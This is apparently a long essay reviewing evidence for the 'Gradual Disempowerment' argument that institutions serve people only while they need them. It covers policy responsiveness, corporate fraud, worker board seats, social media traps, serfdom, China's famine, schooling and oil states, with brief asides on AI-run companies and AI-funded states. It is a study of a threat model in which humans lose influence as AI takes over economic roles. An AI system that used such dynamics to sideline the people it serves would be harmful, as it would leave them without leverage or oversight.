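Gilens's data therefore can't show how much influence the very rich have. Other surveys are unlikely to fill the gap soon, because an ordinary poll of a thousand people includes almost no multimillionaires. Surveys also rarely ask about both assets and policy, according to *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness*, a summary from the WEALTHPOL research project at Oxford.

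### Whether the political conclusion changes

The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the article with Enns in his blog post *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* He accepted the statistical point but doubted that it changed the political conclusion much. Proposals that the affluent preferred still passed more often, and he thought most people had always understood "politicians listen to rich people" as a relative statement.

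Enns answered that many journalists had taken the claim of no influence literally. He thinks this belief may discourage people from voting, since taking part in politics would be pointless if politicians ignored most voters no matter what those voters did. He also argued that the bonus for proposals the affluent prefer is a different mechanism from responsiveness, because politicians don't know how much support differs between income groups, and it would be odd for them to reward a proposal for the size of that difference rather than for its popularity.

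Enns estimates that a proposal with 50% support among the poor had about a 45% chance of passing if the affluent liked it more than the poor did, and about a 20% chance if they liked it less. Enns nevertheless doubts that this difference helps the affluent, because it also applies to proposals that most of them oppose. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, so the pattern favoured a cut that most of the affluent did not support.

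That is true, but it would have been even worse for the poor. If the chance of the cut rose by 10 percentage points, the average affluent person's chance of getting their preferred outcome would fall by 6.6 points and the average poor person's by 8.8, assuming that everyone who didn't support the cut opposed it. With popular proposals, both groups gain, but the affluent gain more. A 1995 proposal to let the president veto single items in a spending bill had the support of 84% of the affluent and 71% of the poor. If its chance of passing rose by 10 points, their chances of getting what they wanted would rise by 6.8 and 4.2 points. The bonus therefore always helps the affluent relative to the poor, even when it harms both, so Gelman's relative reading still holds.

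Something other than either group's opinions probably causes the bonus. Among proposals that half of the affluent supported, about 38% passed when the poor liked them less, and about 24% passed when the poor liked them more. The two rates would be the same if politicians listened only to the affluent, and the second would be higher if they also listened to the poor. Unless politicians deliberately act against the poor, the proposals that the poor prefer must be harder to pass for another reason. They may cost the government more or provoke more business opposition. The political scientist Robert Erikson suggested in 2015 that such proposals face a more difficult political environment.

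Gilens gave Enns comments on the article but seems not to have published a reply in the five months after it appeared. In a comment on the journal's page for the article, the political theorist Terry Bouricius pointed out that nearly all members of Congress are in the top tenth by income. They may share the preferences of the affluent without responding to anyone. One of Gelman's readers suspected that polls miss most elite influence, because pollsters rarely ask about a proposal unless some of the very rich support it. Gilens's data can't show whether this is true, since they include only proposals that pollsters asked about.

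### The public as a whole

Even if the data can't separate income groups, they can still show whether policy follows the public as a whole. Gilens had also recorded the positions of 43 interest groups, which had almost no correlation with public opinion, so Enns could estimate the effects of both at once. He put each variable on a scale from 0 to 1 and found a slope of 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for groups with a mass membership, such as trade unions. Proposals with the most public support had about 22 times the odds of passing of those with the least. For business support, the figure was about 11. The difference between the public and business isn't statistically significant, so the results suggest only that both matter.

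This result is strong evidence that American policy responds at least partly to what people want. But it doesn't show whose preferences policy responds to, because the public's preferences had the same correlation, 0.95, with those of the affluent as with those of the poor. A government that responded only to the affluent would also seem to respond to the public as a whole. The result also doesn't show how much of the response comes from elections. Countries that extended the vote provide better evidence on that.

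### Other countries and other methods

*Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (Elkjær and Klitgaard, 2021) reviewed 25 studies of whether policy responds equally to people with different incomes. The studies contained 1,163 estimates from the United States and other rich democracies. In comparisons of the rich and the poor, policy responded clearly more to the rich in two-thirds of cases and more to the poor in 12%. In comparisons of the rich and the middle class, it responded more to the rich in about 60%.

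The choice of statistical model explained much of the disagreement between studies. Elkjær and Klitgaard estimated that researchers had an 8% chance of finding that policy followed the rich and went against the poor when they analysed each income group separately, and a 59% chance when they put several groups into one model, as Gilens and Page did. A joint model may detect influence that separate models miss, so the more extreme results aren't necessarily wrong. But the rich and the poor agree so much that it would be strange for a government to follow the rich while going against the poor.

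Elkjær and Klitgaard expected political influence to be most unequal in the United States, because the country has greater income inequality, weaker unions and more private money in politics. But the gap in influence between the rich and the middle class was almost the same elsewhere, and the gap between the rich and the poor was larger outside the United States. The larger gap is probably due in part to researchers there using joint models more often. Still, campaign money can't be the main explanation for these gaps, because they are no smaller in countries where it matters much less.

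One explanation that fits many countries is that richer people follow politics more closely. If they know sooner that a recession calls for more public spending, they will ask for it just when a competent government would provide it anyway, so the government will seem to obey them. Elkjær and Torben Iversen found evidence consistent with this in 21 democracies. Short-term changes in social spending followed the wishes of the rich, but its long-run level was closer to what the middle class wanted. Bartels disputed the middle-class finding because the apparent influence of middle-class wishes disappeared when he took account of which parties had governed each country.

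Studies of actual votes avoid some of the problems of polls, but they haven't settled the question either. Brunner, Ross and Washington compared how California's state legislators voted on 77 issues with how residents of rich and poor neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals, and found that lower income didn't mean less representation. A study of Swiss referendums found that only the rich seemed to have any independent influence.

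### Majorities in the American states

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public support for 39 policies in each American state, on subjects from abortion to education, and compared it with state law. Policy responded strongly to opinion but matched what the majority wanted only about half the time.

An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose support for a policy in ten states is 52%, 56%, 60% and so on up to 88%, and each state adopts it only when support passes 70%. Five states adopt it and five don't, although a majority wants it in all ten. Congruence is 50%, the rate expected from coin tosses, even though the policy depends entirely on opinion. Citizens influence policy in this example, but they need much more than a majority to get their way.

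Legislative inertia has the same effect in Gilens's data, even for the affluent. When the affluent and the poor differed on a proposal, it had slightly less than an even chance of passing even if 80% of the affluent supported it. Inertia also blocks changes people don't want, so it does the most harm to those who dislike the existing laws.

Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw followed opinion and policy in the American states over more than eight decades for *Dynamic Democracy* (2022) and found that state governments respond slowly in the short term but adapt to what voters want over the long term. If a state closed 5% of the remaining gap between its laws and public opinion each year (an invented rate), it would close less than a fifth of the original gap in four years, the period Gilens allowed for a proposal to pass. It would close about 40% in ten years and half in about fourteen. Studies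 that use such a short period therefore make governments look less responsive than they are over the long term, although people who need a change now may not be able to wait that long.

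## Whether firms serve owners, workers and customers

Firms should find it harder than governments to ignore the people they deal with, because those people can leave more easily. A customer who dislikes a shop can try another one the same day, a shareholder can sell her shares in minutes, and a worker can hand in his notice, while a voter who dislikes a law may wait decades for it to change. But owners, workers and customers want different things, so a firm may serve one group well and another badly. A wage cut can raise profits at the workers' expense, and a cartel can enrich owners and workers while it overcharges customers.

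### Owners who don't run the firm

Legally, shareholders elect a company's directors, and the directors appoint its managers. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that this had become largely a formality in the biggest American companies. In some of them, such as the Pennsylvania Railroad, nobody owned as much as 1% of the shares. Berle and Means concluded that managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest corporations outside finance, because no shareholder had a large enough stake to remove the managers. They called this the separation of ownership and control.

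Their classification shows who could have dismissed the managers, but not how the managers used their freedom. A manager nobody can dismiss may still run the firm well, out of pride or because he owns shares. Later researchers therefore studied matters where the interests of managers and owners clearly conflict, such as managers' pay and fraud.

Shareholders have a reason to reward a chief executive for results she affects, but not for good luck. The landlord in the farm example couldn't tell effort from weather. With a rain gauge, he could subtract the effect of the rain before working out the tenant's share, which would spare the tenant some risk without weakening his incentive to work. The directors of an oil company can make a similar adjustment using the price of oil, on which their chief executive has almost no effect.

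In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) tested whether boards use such information. They isolated the part of each firm's performance that came from events outside the chief executive's control, such as changes in oil prices, and measured how pay responded to it. Pay rose as much for a dollar gained by luck as for any other dollar. Bertrand and Mullainathan suspected that many chief executives had gained control over how their pay was set and took more whenever the firm was doing well. Better-governed firms, such as those with a large shareholder on the board, paid less for luck, which fits this explanation. A large shareholder receives enough of the money saved on pay to make arguing with the chief executive worthwhile.

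Boards may have more innocent reasons to pay CEOs for luck. An oil boom may raise what rival firms would offer, so the board has to match it. *Should companies reward CEOs for being lucky?* points out that many firms can choose whether to pay a bonus, and argues that rewarding luck may make it easier for them to keep their promises about pay. Neither explanation easily accounts for the difference between well-governed and badly governed firms, although those firms may differ in other ways. Pay for luck persisted in American companies for about a decade after 1997, then declined around the time new rules made companies disclose more about performance pay and count share options as an expense. If the rules caused the decline, shareholders had been paying for luck partly because they couldn't see they were doing it.

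Even a generous bonus is a small sum for a company worth billions, so pay for luck matters to owners mainly as a sign that their directors don't bargain hard for them.

### How much fraud stays hidden

Fraud can cost owners far more, but counting the frauds that come to light doesn't show how many stay hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated the hidden part by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large American public companies. Andersen collapsed after a scandal in late 2001 at one of its clients, the energy company Enron. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who were afraid of missing another Enron. Journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, also examined these companies more closely.

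Dyck, Morse and Zingales assumed that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies before the scandal, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. If both assumptions are true, the rate of old frauds exposed among Andersen's former clients is the true rate of fraud. Dividing the rate of exposed fraud among other companies by this figure gives the share of frauds that normally come to light.

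One of their measures was restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts for something more serious than a clerical slip. Their sample had 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. Their published ratio and total imply that, by the end of 2003, false accounts predating the scandal had come to light at about 51 of the Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 of the others (4.9%). The second rate is about a third of the first, so about a third of such cases would normally come to light.

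The ratio for frauds that auditors detected was similar, at 0.29, but it implies only seven cases among Andersen's clients and 14 elsewhere, so a few cases either way would change it a lot. Dyck and colleagues pooled the two measures and got 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45.

The assumption that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies held up fairly well. They never looked worse on eight measures of misconduct for 1998 to 2000, and the two groups no longer differed significantly from 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had presumably faded. The assumption that this scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's clients is almost certainly false, because no inspection finds everything. But if some of those frauds stayed hidden, the share of frauds that comes to light is even lower than a third.

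Dyck and colleagues' best-known result, an estimate that 10% of large public companies commit fraud in an average year, is less certain. Between 1998 and 2005, an average of about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dyck and colleagues divided this by 0.33, their estimate of the share of fraud that is detected, to get 10%. However, the 0.33 comes from accounting offences, while securities fraud also includes things like hiding a price-fixing scheme from investors. Their own ratio for securities fraud in general was 0.47, which would give about 7%. They consider 0.47 too high because new auditors were not looking for price-fixing. They are probably right, but the exact figure depends on this judgement. The cases are also allegations, since almost all such lawsuits settle before a court decides whether there was fraud.

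Dyck and colleagues combined the 10% with other researchers' estimates of what a fraud costs and concluded that fraud destroys 1.6% of the value of American public companies each year, or $830 billion in 2021. The 2021 figure uses a fraud rate from 1998 to 2005, although Congress tightened the law on company accounts in 2002.

One critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that there is no massive gap between what shareholders want and what companies do, and that people are usually happy to buy shares. The estimate of 1.6% is compatible with this. An investor who earns 6.4% a year instead of the 8% that perfectly honest managers would have delivered (both figures are invented) still does better than with most savings accounts. But people's willingness to buy shares is weak evidence that managers are faithful, because buyers pay less for shares when they expect waste.

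The critic's conclusion is still roughly right for large public companies. Unlike citizens, most shareholders want the same thing, a financial return, and they can see roughly how much they are getting from the daily share price. The critic therefore expected companies run by AI to go on enriching their owners. That would do little for people who own no shares, and even a company that served its owners perfectly would serve people in proportion to their wealth.

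### Seats on the board for workers

Workers influence a firm mainly because it needs them and they can leave. Through codetermination, many European countries also give workers some formal say in how firms are run. Laws that introduce or abolish worker seats on company boards are a useful test of the effect of formal participation, because firms need their workers just as much either way.

German companies have a supervisory board, which appoints and can dismiss the managers. In firms with 500 to 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of its members. In larger firms they elect half, but the shareholders have a casting vote. Before 1994, smaller stock corporations also had to give workers a third of the seats. A reform abolished this requirement for corporations founded after 10 August 1994 but kept it for older ones. Two similar small companies founded a few months apart could therefore have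 different boards for years.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) used German social security records to compare wages in corporations founded shortly before and shortly after that date. Because older firms may pay differently for other reasons, the study also compared limited liability companies of the same ages, which the reform did not affect. Worker seats had no detectable effect on wages, and the data rule out an effect larger than about 4%. They also did not change pay inequality within firms or the share of revenue that went to workers. The results were the same in industries where firms had more profit to share.

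Worker seats didn't harm the firms either. In 1979 Jensen and Meckling predicted that workers with such power would begin "eating it up" by turning the firm's assets into benefits for themselves, and that investors would then refuse to fund the firm. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining found no sign of this. An early summary of their study reported that firms with worker directors had 40 to 50% more long-term capital. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026), by Jäger and Schoefer, reports only that these firms' capital intensity was slightly higher, if anything, so the safer conclusion is that investment did not fall.

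Finland introduced a milder arrangement in 1991. Firms with at least 150 employees had to let workers take part in management, but each firm could negotiate the form with them. If they failed to agree, workers could claim a fifth of the seats on a board or management group that the firm chose. Most firms set up an advisory council instead. In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024) compared firms above and below the threshold before and after the law. Using an earlier survey, they estimated that the law had raised the share of firms with worker representation by about 50 percentage points among firms just above the threshold.

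Output per worker rose by about 7% in the larger firms relative to the smaller ones. Wages rose by about 2%, mostly for the lower paid, but this increase is barely distinguishable from chance. The share of workers who left in a given year without moving to another job fell by about two percentage points, or 14%. Workers took as much sick leave as before, and about as many left for other jobs, so the law doesn't seem to have made the firms much more pleasant to work for. Workers did rate their job quality slightly higher in surveys.

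Harju and colleagues think representatives helped mainly by passing information between workers and managers. A manager who explains that orders have collapsed may persuade workers to accept shorter hours instead of dismissals. Finland was in a deep recession at the time, so the law might save fewer jobs in an ordinary year.

Jäger and Schoefer give three reasons for the small effects. Worker directors are almost always in a minority, so shareholders can outvote them. Many European workplaces already consult their staff informally, so board seats add little. Other institutions, such as unions that negotiate pay for a whole industry, may already do what worker directors would. In Germany, collective agreements covered about 52% of workers in 2020, compared with about 6% in the American private sector.

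The first reason means these studies cannot show that real control would make no difference, because they examine a weak form of participation, a vote that the other side can always defeat. The other two reasons suggest that the same weak vote might achieve more in a country where workers have little other influence. Some evidence points against this, as worker representation on the boards of large French firms after 2015 had similar effects even though French labour relations are much more hostile. Jäger, Schoefer and Shakked Noy also examined ten major reforms in European democracies and found no significant effect on wage growth or on labour's share of income, but national figures are too noisy to rule out moderate effects.

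American unions, which negotiate with one employer at a time and can call a strike, are typically associated with wages 10 to 20% higher. Part of that gap may arise because unions find it easier to organise firms that already pay well. Still, it suggests that workers raise their pay more by threatening to strike than by holding a minority of board seats. If so, much of their influence comes from the firm's need for them, as Kulveit and colleagues claim.

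### Why firms usually follow their customers

A baker doesn't need to know why people like his bread. If it gets worse or more expensive, some customers will switch to another bakery, and he will have to do better or lose the business. Customers who never compare bakeries benefit too, because the baker can't tell them from those who do. Purchases also express preferences more precisely than votes. A voter has to choose a party's policies on taxes, schools and defence together, while a customer can buy a rye loaf without also choosing white bread.

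This kind of competition makes firms respond faster than governments. In April 1985 the Coca-Cola Company changed the recipe for its main drink. Thousands of customers complained, and the company brought the old version back in July.

However, firms respond to how much money people will spend rather than how many people want a product. Suppose a drug company can develop only one of two medicines. Ten million people would pay $200 each for a baldness cure, a total of $2 billion, and 100 million would pay $5 each for a cure for a fatal fever, a total of $500 million. A company that follows demand perfectly makes the baldness cure, although ten times as many people want the fever cure and want it much more urgently. The coffee chain had the same limitation.

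Even customers with money can't influence firms that have no rivals. Their spending also guides firms badly when they can't judge what they are buying, as when a garage replaces a part that wasn't broken, or when the harm falls on someone else, as with a factory's smoke. Economists have long known of these failures. In two others, buyers have plenty of choice and know the product well, but their use of it is still a poor guide to what they want. The best evidence of both comes from social media.

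### Using more than one wants to

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, paying some of them to spend less time on social media for three weeks. This group kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media use is partly habit. Other participants received an app that let them limit their own future screen time, and they cut their use of social media and similar apps by about 16%.

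The second result is more telling, because someone who already spent as much time online as she wanted would have no reason to restrict herself tomorrow. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. That figure comes from a mathematical model of habits and temptation, so it is less certain than the fall in use they measured directly.

A platform that sells advertising earns more the longer people stay, so it responds to the hours they spend, including those they wish they had spent on something else. Firms also sell apps that block social media, but people have to recognise that they have a problem before they look for such an app.

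### Products that many users would rather nobody had

Another kind of failure can occur even when everyone has perfect self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much TikTok or Instagram was worth to them, using a method that discourages exaggeration. Each student says which payments on a list would persuade her to deactivate her account for four weeks. The researchers then pick a payment at random. If she has accepted that payment, she gets the money and deactivates her account; otherwise, she keeps it.

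Suppose the account is really worth $50 to her. If she says it's worth $70 and the random payment is $60, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she says it's worth $30 and the payment is $40, she gives up the account for $10 less than it is worth to her. She therefore does best to answer truthfully.

The students first said how much they would need to be paid to leave while everyone else stayed, then how much they would need if the other participating students at their university were leaving too. Finally, they considered switching off the accounts of all participating students at once, including their own, and could either demand a payment or give one up to make it happen.

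| Average among active users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave while the others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when the others are leaving | $39 | $37 |
| Payment needed for everyone to leave together | −$24 | −$6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave together | 60% | 46% |

The negative sums mean that the average user would pay to have the platform switched off for the whole group. The first and third rows show how the trap works. The average user is $24 worse off than she would be on a campus without TikTok. If she left by herself, she would lose a further $55, for a total loss of $79, so she keeps using TikTok. The platform's owner sees only the $55 she would need to give it up.

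*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) found that the average student, counting the minority who didn't use TikTok, would pay $43 to have it switched off. Non-users evidently suffer from the platform too. Users who wished that a platform didn't exist most often said they stayed because they were afraid of missing out.

To check whether this result simply reflected a dislike of technology companies or of other people staring at their phones, Bursztyn and colleagues asked the same questions about map apps, whose non-users lose little when others use them. People valued these apps less when everyone would lose them together, but the value stayed large and positive. The negative sums for social media therefore probably have something to do with social media itself.

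The researchers would go ahead with the joint deactivation only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely were keener on the joint deactivation, so these doubts probably made the estimates understate support for it. But the estimates may overstate support for another reason. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who love a platform may be the least willing to do so. A month without TikTok may also appeal to students who wouldn't want to lose it for good. The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, because most Instagram users would not pay to have it switched off.

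A firm that profits from such a trap has a reason to make life harder for non-users instead of improving its product. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the green bubbles around messages from Android phones may help sell iPhones this way, by marking out people who don't have one. They also asked about luxury goods, and many people said they would rather live in a world without them. That question involved no money, so the answers are weaker evidence than the sums for TikTok.

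### Where buying steers well

The ordinary case for markets still holds. For most goods, price, variety and quality follow demand, weighted by what people can pay. Shops sell gluten-free bread and shoes in unusual sizes without being told to by a government, because enough people will pay for them. The maps result also supports this case, since people still put a high value on a product when they imagine everybody losing it.

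Customers' purchases push firms to serve them well when customers can judge the product, can switch to a good alternative, and bear the effects of their choice themselves rather than passing them on to others. Food, clothes and furniture mostly meet these conditions. Medical treatment and pension plans are often hard to judge, because buyers may not learn for years whether they chose well. Social media users have trouble switching, since a rival app is of little use if their friends aren't on it, and their choices affect others, because each person who joins makes it harder for others to stay away.

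In the last case, more competition might not help, because a second platform could trap students in the same way. A dissatisfied student can't solve the problem by leaving, because she would bear all the disadvantages of leaving and hardly change anything for other students. Olson found the same obstacle in large groups. Students who want the platform gone would have to act together, for example by agreeing to leave on the same day or by supporting a tax or a legal restriction.

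## When institutions need people but do not serve them

The threat of a strike helps American unions raise pay, but it works only if workers are free to stop working. An employer who badly needs them has a reason to take that freedom away, and in that case the implicit channel would harm the people it is supposed to protect.

### Scarce labour and serfdom

In 1550 Russian peasants could still leave their landlords. A century later the law tied them, as serfs, to an estate and its owner. The economist Evsey Domar (1969) argued in *The Causes of Slavery* that they lost their freedom because landowners needed them so much.

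From the late fifteenth century, Moscow fought long wars on its western and southern borders. Taxes could not pay for its armies, so the government gave land to its soldiers and expected them to live off the peasants who farmed it. Meanwhile, the conquest of the Volga region, which began in 1552, opened up better soil. Many peasants moved there to escape heavy taxes and the violence of Ivan the Terrible's rule, and landowners competed for the peasants who stayed.

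Suppose a family can grow ten sacks of grain a year on free land. They won't work for a landowner for less than ten sacks, and if his soil is no better, they will grow only ten there, leaving him nothing. But if the government forbids them to leave his land, and they need six sacks to survive, he can take the other four.

Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no farm work cannot all exist together, although any two can. The northern American colonies had free land and free farmers, but few large estates. The Russian government wanted estates and had plenty of land, so it ended the peasants' freedom.

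When a growing population fills the land, the wage of a free worker falls towards six sacks. Owning people then brings little profit, so they become free, in Domar's words, "provided they stay poor". This is almost the opposite of the dependence view, because in his account peasants are safest from serfdom when landowners can easily find workers.

Domar argued that free land produces free farmers unless a government intervenes, so scarce labor doesn't always lead to serfdom. His model can't predict when a government will intervene, and he admitted that it did little to explain what happened in England after the Black Death.

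### The Black Death in the West and the East

The plague of 1348–49 killed at least a third of England's people. Parliament ordered labourers to accept their old wages, but serfdom still faded over the next two centuries. Domar suggested that landlords couldn't agree on a response, because those who had lost the most peasants wanted other landlords' peasants to be free to move. In much of eastern Europe, landlords tightened their control as the population fell, which historians call the second serfdom.

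*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model in which scarcity can have either result. In the farm example, the landlord had to leave his tenant as well off as in the tenant's next-best occupation, which economists call his outside option. In the new model, employers can also make the outside option worse by spending money on "guns", a term that includes armed guards, the confiscation of identity papers and friendly courts. If a worker's outside option is worth ū and coercion would leave him worse off by g when he tried to leave, the employer only has to offer him a deal worth ū − g.

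The employer pays a wage only when the work succeeds, and each extra unit of coercion lowers that wage by one unit. Coercion therefore saves more money when the work succeeds more often. If the chance of success is a and the guns cost g²/8 (an invented cost), the employer's gain from coercion is

a g − g²/8

The employer's payoff is largest when g = 4a, where g is the amount of coercion and a is the probability that the work succeeds. He chooses g = 2 if the work succeeds half the time and g = 3 if it succeeds three-quarters of the time. Coercion reduces what the worker ends up with by g, so a worker with an outside option of 10 ends up with 8 in the first job and 7 in the second. More productive employers want more effort, so they coerce more, and a coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer.

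When workers have a better outside option, the employer has to offer them a better deal. Their effort then costs the employer more, so he asks for less of it and has less reason to coerce them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add that coerced workers often earn nearly as much as free ones, so a study that measured only income could miss most of the harm.

When workers become scarce, their output sells for more, which encourages coercion. They can also earn more elsewhere, which discourages it. Coercion increases if the value of a worker's output rises by more than his outside option does. These invented figures show a case of each kind:

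| | Value of a worker's output | What he could earn elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall in population | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Afterwards, in the West | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Afterwards, in the East | 14 | 7 | 7 |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky think something like this happened. A western serf could run away to a town that was short of workers. Eastern towns were fewer and weaker, and western demand for eastern grain made a serf's work there more valuable. This reading of the history is plausible, but the article doesn't test it with data on prices and wages.

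In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie tested the model's logic on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. On balance, lords coerced serfs more where there was more land per worker, although the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. Because all the villages were in one serf society, the result shows what made lords harsher but doesn't explain why some countries had serfs and others didn't.

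The model also suggests that slavery should be more common in work that needs effort than in work that needs skill and care. Coerced workers have no reason to learn skills that make them more valuable to their present employer, because he would respond with more coercion. They may also sabotage his equipment. This difference partly supports Duvenaud's view that modern states treated people well because free and educated workers produce more. But such workers benefit from being needed mainly because they can withhold their skill, much as western serfs could withhold their labour by leaving.

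### Famine where the harvests were best

Between 16.5 million and 45 million people died in the Chinese countryside from 1959 to 1961, in the deadliest famine in history. The state depended heavily on the peasants who died. It used their grain to feed city workers, pay for imported machinery and build up reserves, and the Communist Party had risen to power with their support.

China had enough food in 1959. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, estimated that after the state took its share of that year's harvest, the countryside kept about 2,300 calories per person per day, nearly three times the 800 or so that people needed to stay alive. So some areas must have had far less than others. Deaths were highest in the provinces that produced the most grain per person.

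Meng, Qian and Yared blame this on how the state set its grain quotas. At the start of each year it estimated each region's harvest and claimed nearly everything above what the region needed for food and seed. Productive regions therefore had to deliver a larger share. Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so the estimates relied on figures from at least two years earlier. The quota stayed the same even if the new harvest was poor.

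The study illustrates the effect with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of grain. Harvests fall by 20% one year in five, and the state sets quotas that would give all three places equal amounts on average:

| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Poor harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Taken or delivered every year | −106 | −29 | +134 |
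| Left to eat after a normal harvest | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat after a poor harvest | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a poor year the country grows 336 tons of grain and needs only 300, but Region A goes hungry. It is the better farming region, so it loses more grain than Region B when harvests fall 20%, and its quota doesn't change.

Chinese officials exaggerated harvests during these years, which could have created a false link between harvests and deaths. Meng and colleagues therefore estimated harvests from weather, soil, land area and population. They also used the 1990 census to count survivors born around the time of the famine, and found fewer in counties with good conditions for growing grain. Political zeal doesn't explain the pattern, since the most productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous. By a rough calculation, the quota system accounts for 32% to 43% of the deaths.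 Other causes may include zealous local leaders and waste in the communal kitchens.

The state set rigid quotas because local leaders, who knew their harvests better than Beijing did, often understated them to keep grain back, much as factory managers in a planned economy understate what they can produce. A fixed quota removed this temptation because a false report no longer reduced what a village owed. The state needed the peasants' grain and so had reason to distrust them, and the quotas it adopted to get the grain couldn't adjust when the harvest failed.

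The government had banned private grain stores and private markets and stopped peasants from moving away, so when the communal kitchen ran out, they could only scavenge or eat unripe crops from the fields, which was illegal. The leaders understood that they depended on the peasants' goodwill. In 1957 Mao warned party members not to repeat what he called Stalin's mistake of taking too much grain, which he thought had turned Soviet peasants against their government. But in 1959 the state took a larger share of the harvest than it had in 1957.

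### Schools that taught obedience

Kulveit and colleagues give mass schooling as an example of states serving citizens because they depend on them. They argue that states needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, and they cite a study by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan for the claim that universal schooling was a response to this dependence. But in *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), Paglayan argues that governments built mass school systems after outbreaks of violence that threatened the state, to teach the next generation to obey.

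Paglayan argues that a civil war or uprising convinces the ruling elite that neither repression nor concessions will be enough to keep order, and that the masses lack moral discipline. In Chile, for example, primary schooling grew fastest after the civil war of 1859 in the provinces that had rebelled, which is hard to explain if the government mainly wanted skilled workers. In UC San Diego's *Education systems were first designed to suppress dissent*, she says politicians expected children to learn good behaviour from school routines, such as sitting still and marching in silence to the breakroom.

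Her evidence therefore supports only part of the claim. States did build schools because they depended on their people, but they needed obedience from them. They therefore had a reason to teach children to read official texts and respect the law, but no particular reason to teach them to question either.

Democracy doesn't explain most of the growth of schooling either, because in Europe and Latin America most children were already in primary school before their countries became democracies. The United States is an exception, since almost all white men could vote by the 1830s, when the movement for public schools began, as Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, a review of Paglayan's later book, notes. *The Political Origins of Primary Education Systems* (Ansell and Lindvall, 2013) found that between 1870 and 1939, liberal and social democratic governments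 centralised schools in democracies, and conservative and fascist governments did so in autocracies. That concerns who controlled schools rather than how many children attended, but it suggests that fear of rebellion wasn't the only motive.

A policy can also help people whatever its purpose. A girl who learned to read in a school designed to teach obedience could read both the law and a banned newspaper. Kulveit and colleagues say that autocratic governments' investment in education in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy two generations later. If they are right, the rulers' need for educated people eventually benefited those people, though probably not as the rulers intended. The Cato Institute's *Raised to Obey*, another review of the book, calls her historical evidence powerful but says she may go too far in blaming the wish to pacify people for what happens in schools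 today.

### States that live on oil

States with large oil revenues are the closest real equivalent of the imaginary territory that funded its health service with mineral revenue. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on rent from natural resources. They need few taxpayers, so if being needed protects people, we would expect their governments to be less accountable to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use them to illustrate what might happen to a state funded by taxes on AI profits.

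In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Oil exporters were more authoritarian than otherwise similar countries, and not only in the Middle East. Exporters of other minerals were also more authoritarian, but exporters of farm products were not.

Ross considered three explanations for the link between oil and autocracy. The rentier effect comes closest to the dependence view. A government with oil can keep taxes low and hand out benefits, so people make fewer demands on it. The other two explanations are that oil money can pay for more police and soldiers, and that growth from oil may not create the educated workforce and city jobs that tend to precede democracy. Better-funded police would strengthen a ruler even if he still needed taxpayers, so the overall link probably overstates the effect of not needing people.

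Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the link between resource wealth and authoritarianism in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil exporters differ from other countries in many lasting ways, and a country with weak institutions may depend on oil because it never developed other industries. They therefore compared each country with its own past, using data that began long before most of them produced oil. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and some results suggested that resources helped democracy.

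Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that this long view mixes two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil. Governments then took over the industry and collected the money themselves. Andersen and Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data, allowing the effect of oil to change at that point, and found that oil made transitions to democracy less likely in the later period.

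The reply is persuasive because the theory is about government income, and a ruler still depends on taxpayers when the oil money goes to a foreign company. But Andersen and Ross proposed the turning point after an earlier test had found no effect, and the period after that point covers only a few decades. The evidence best supports the view that oil money helps existing autocrats survive. It rarely seems to destroy established democracies. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in the 1960s and remains one.

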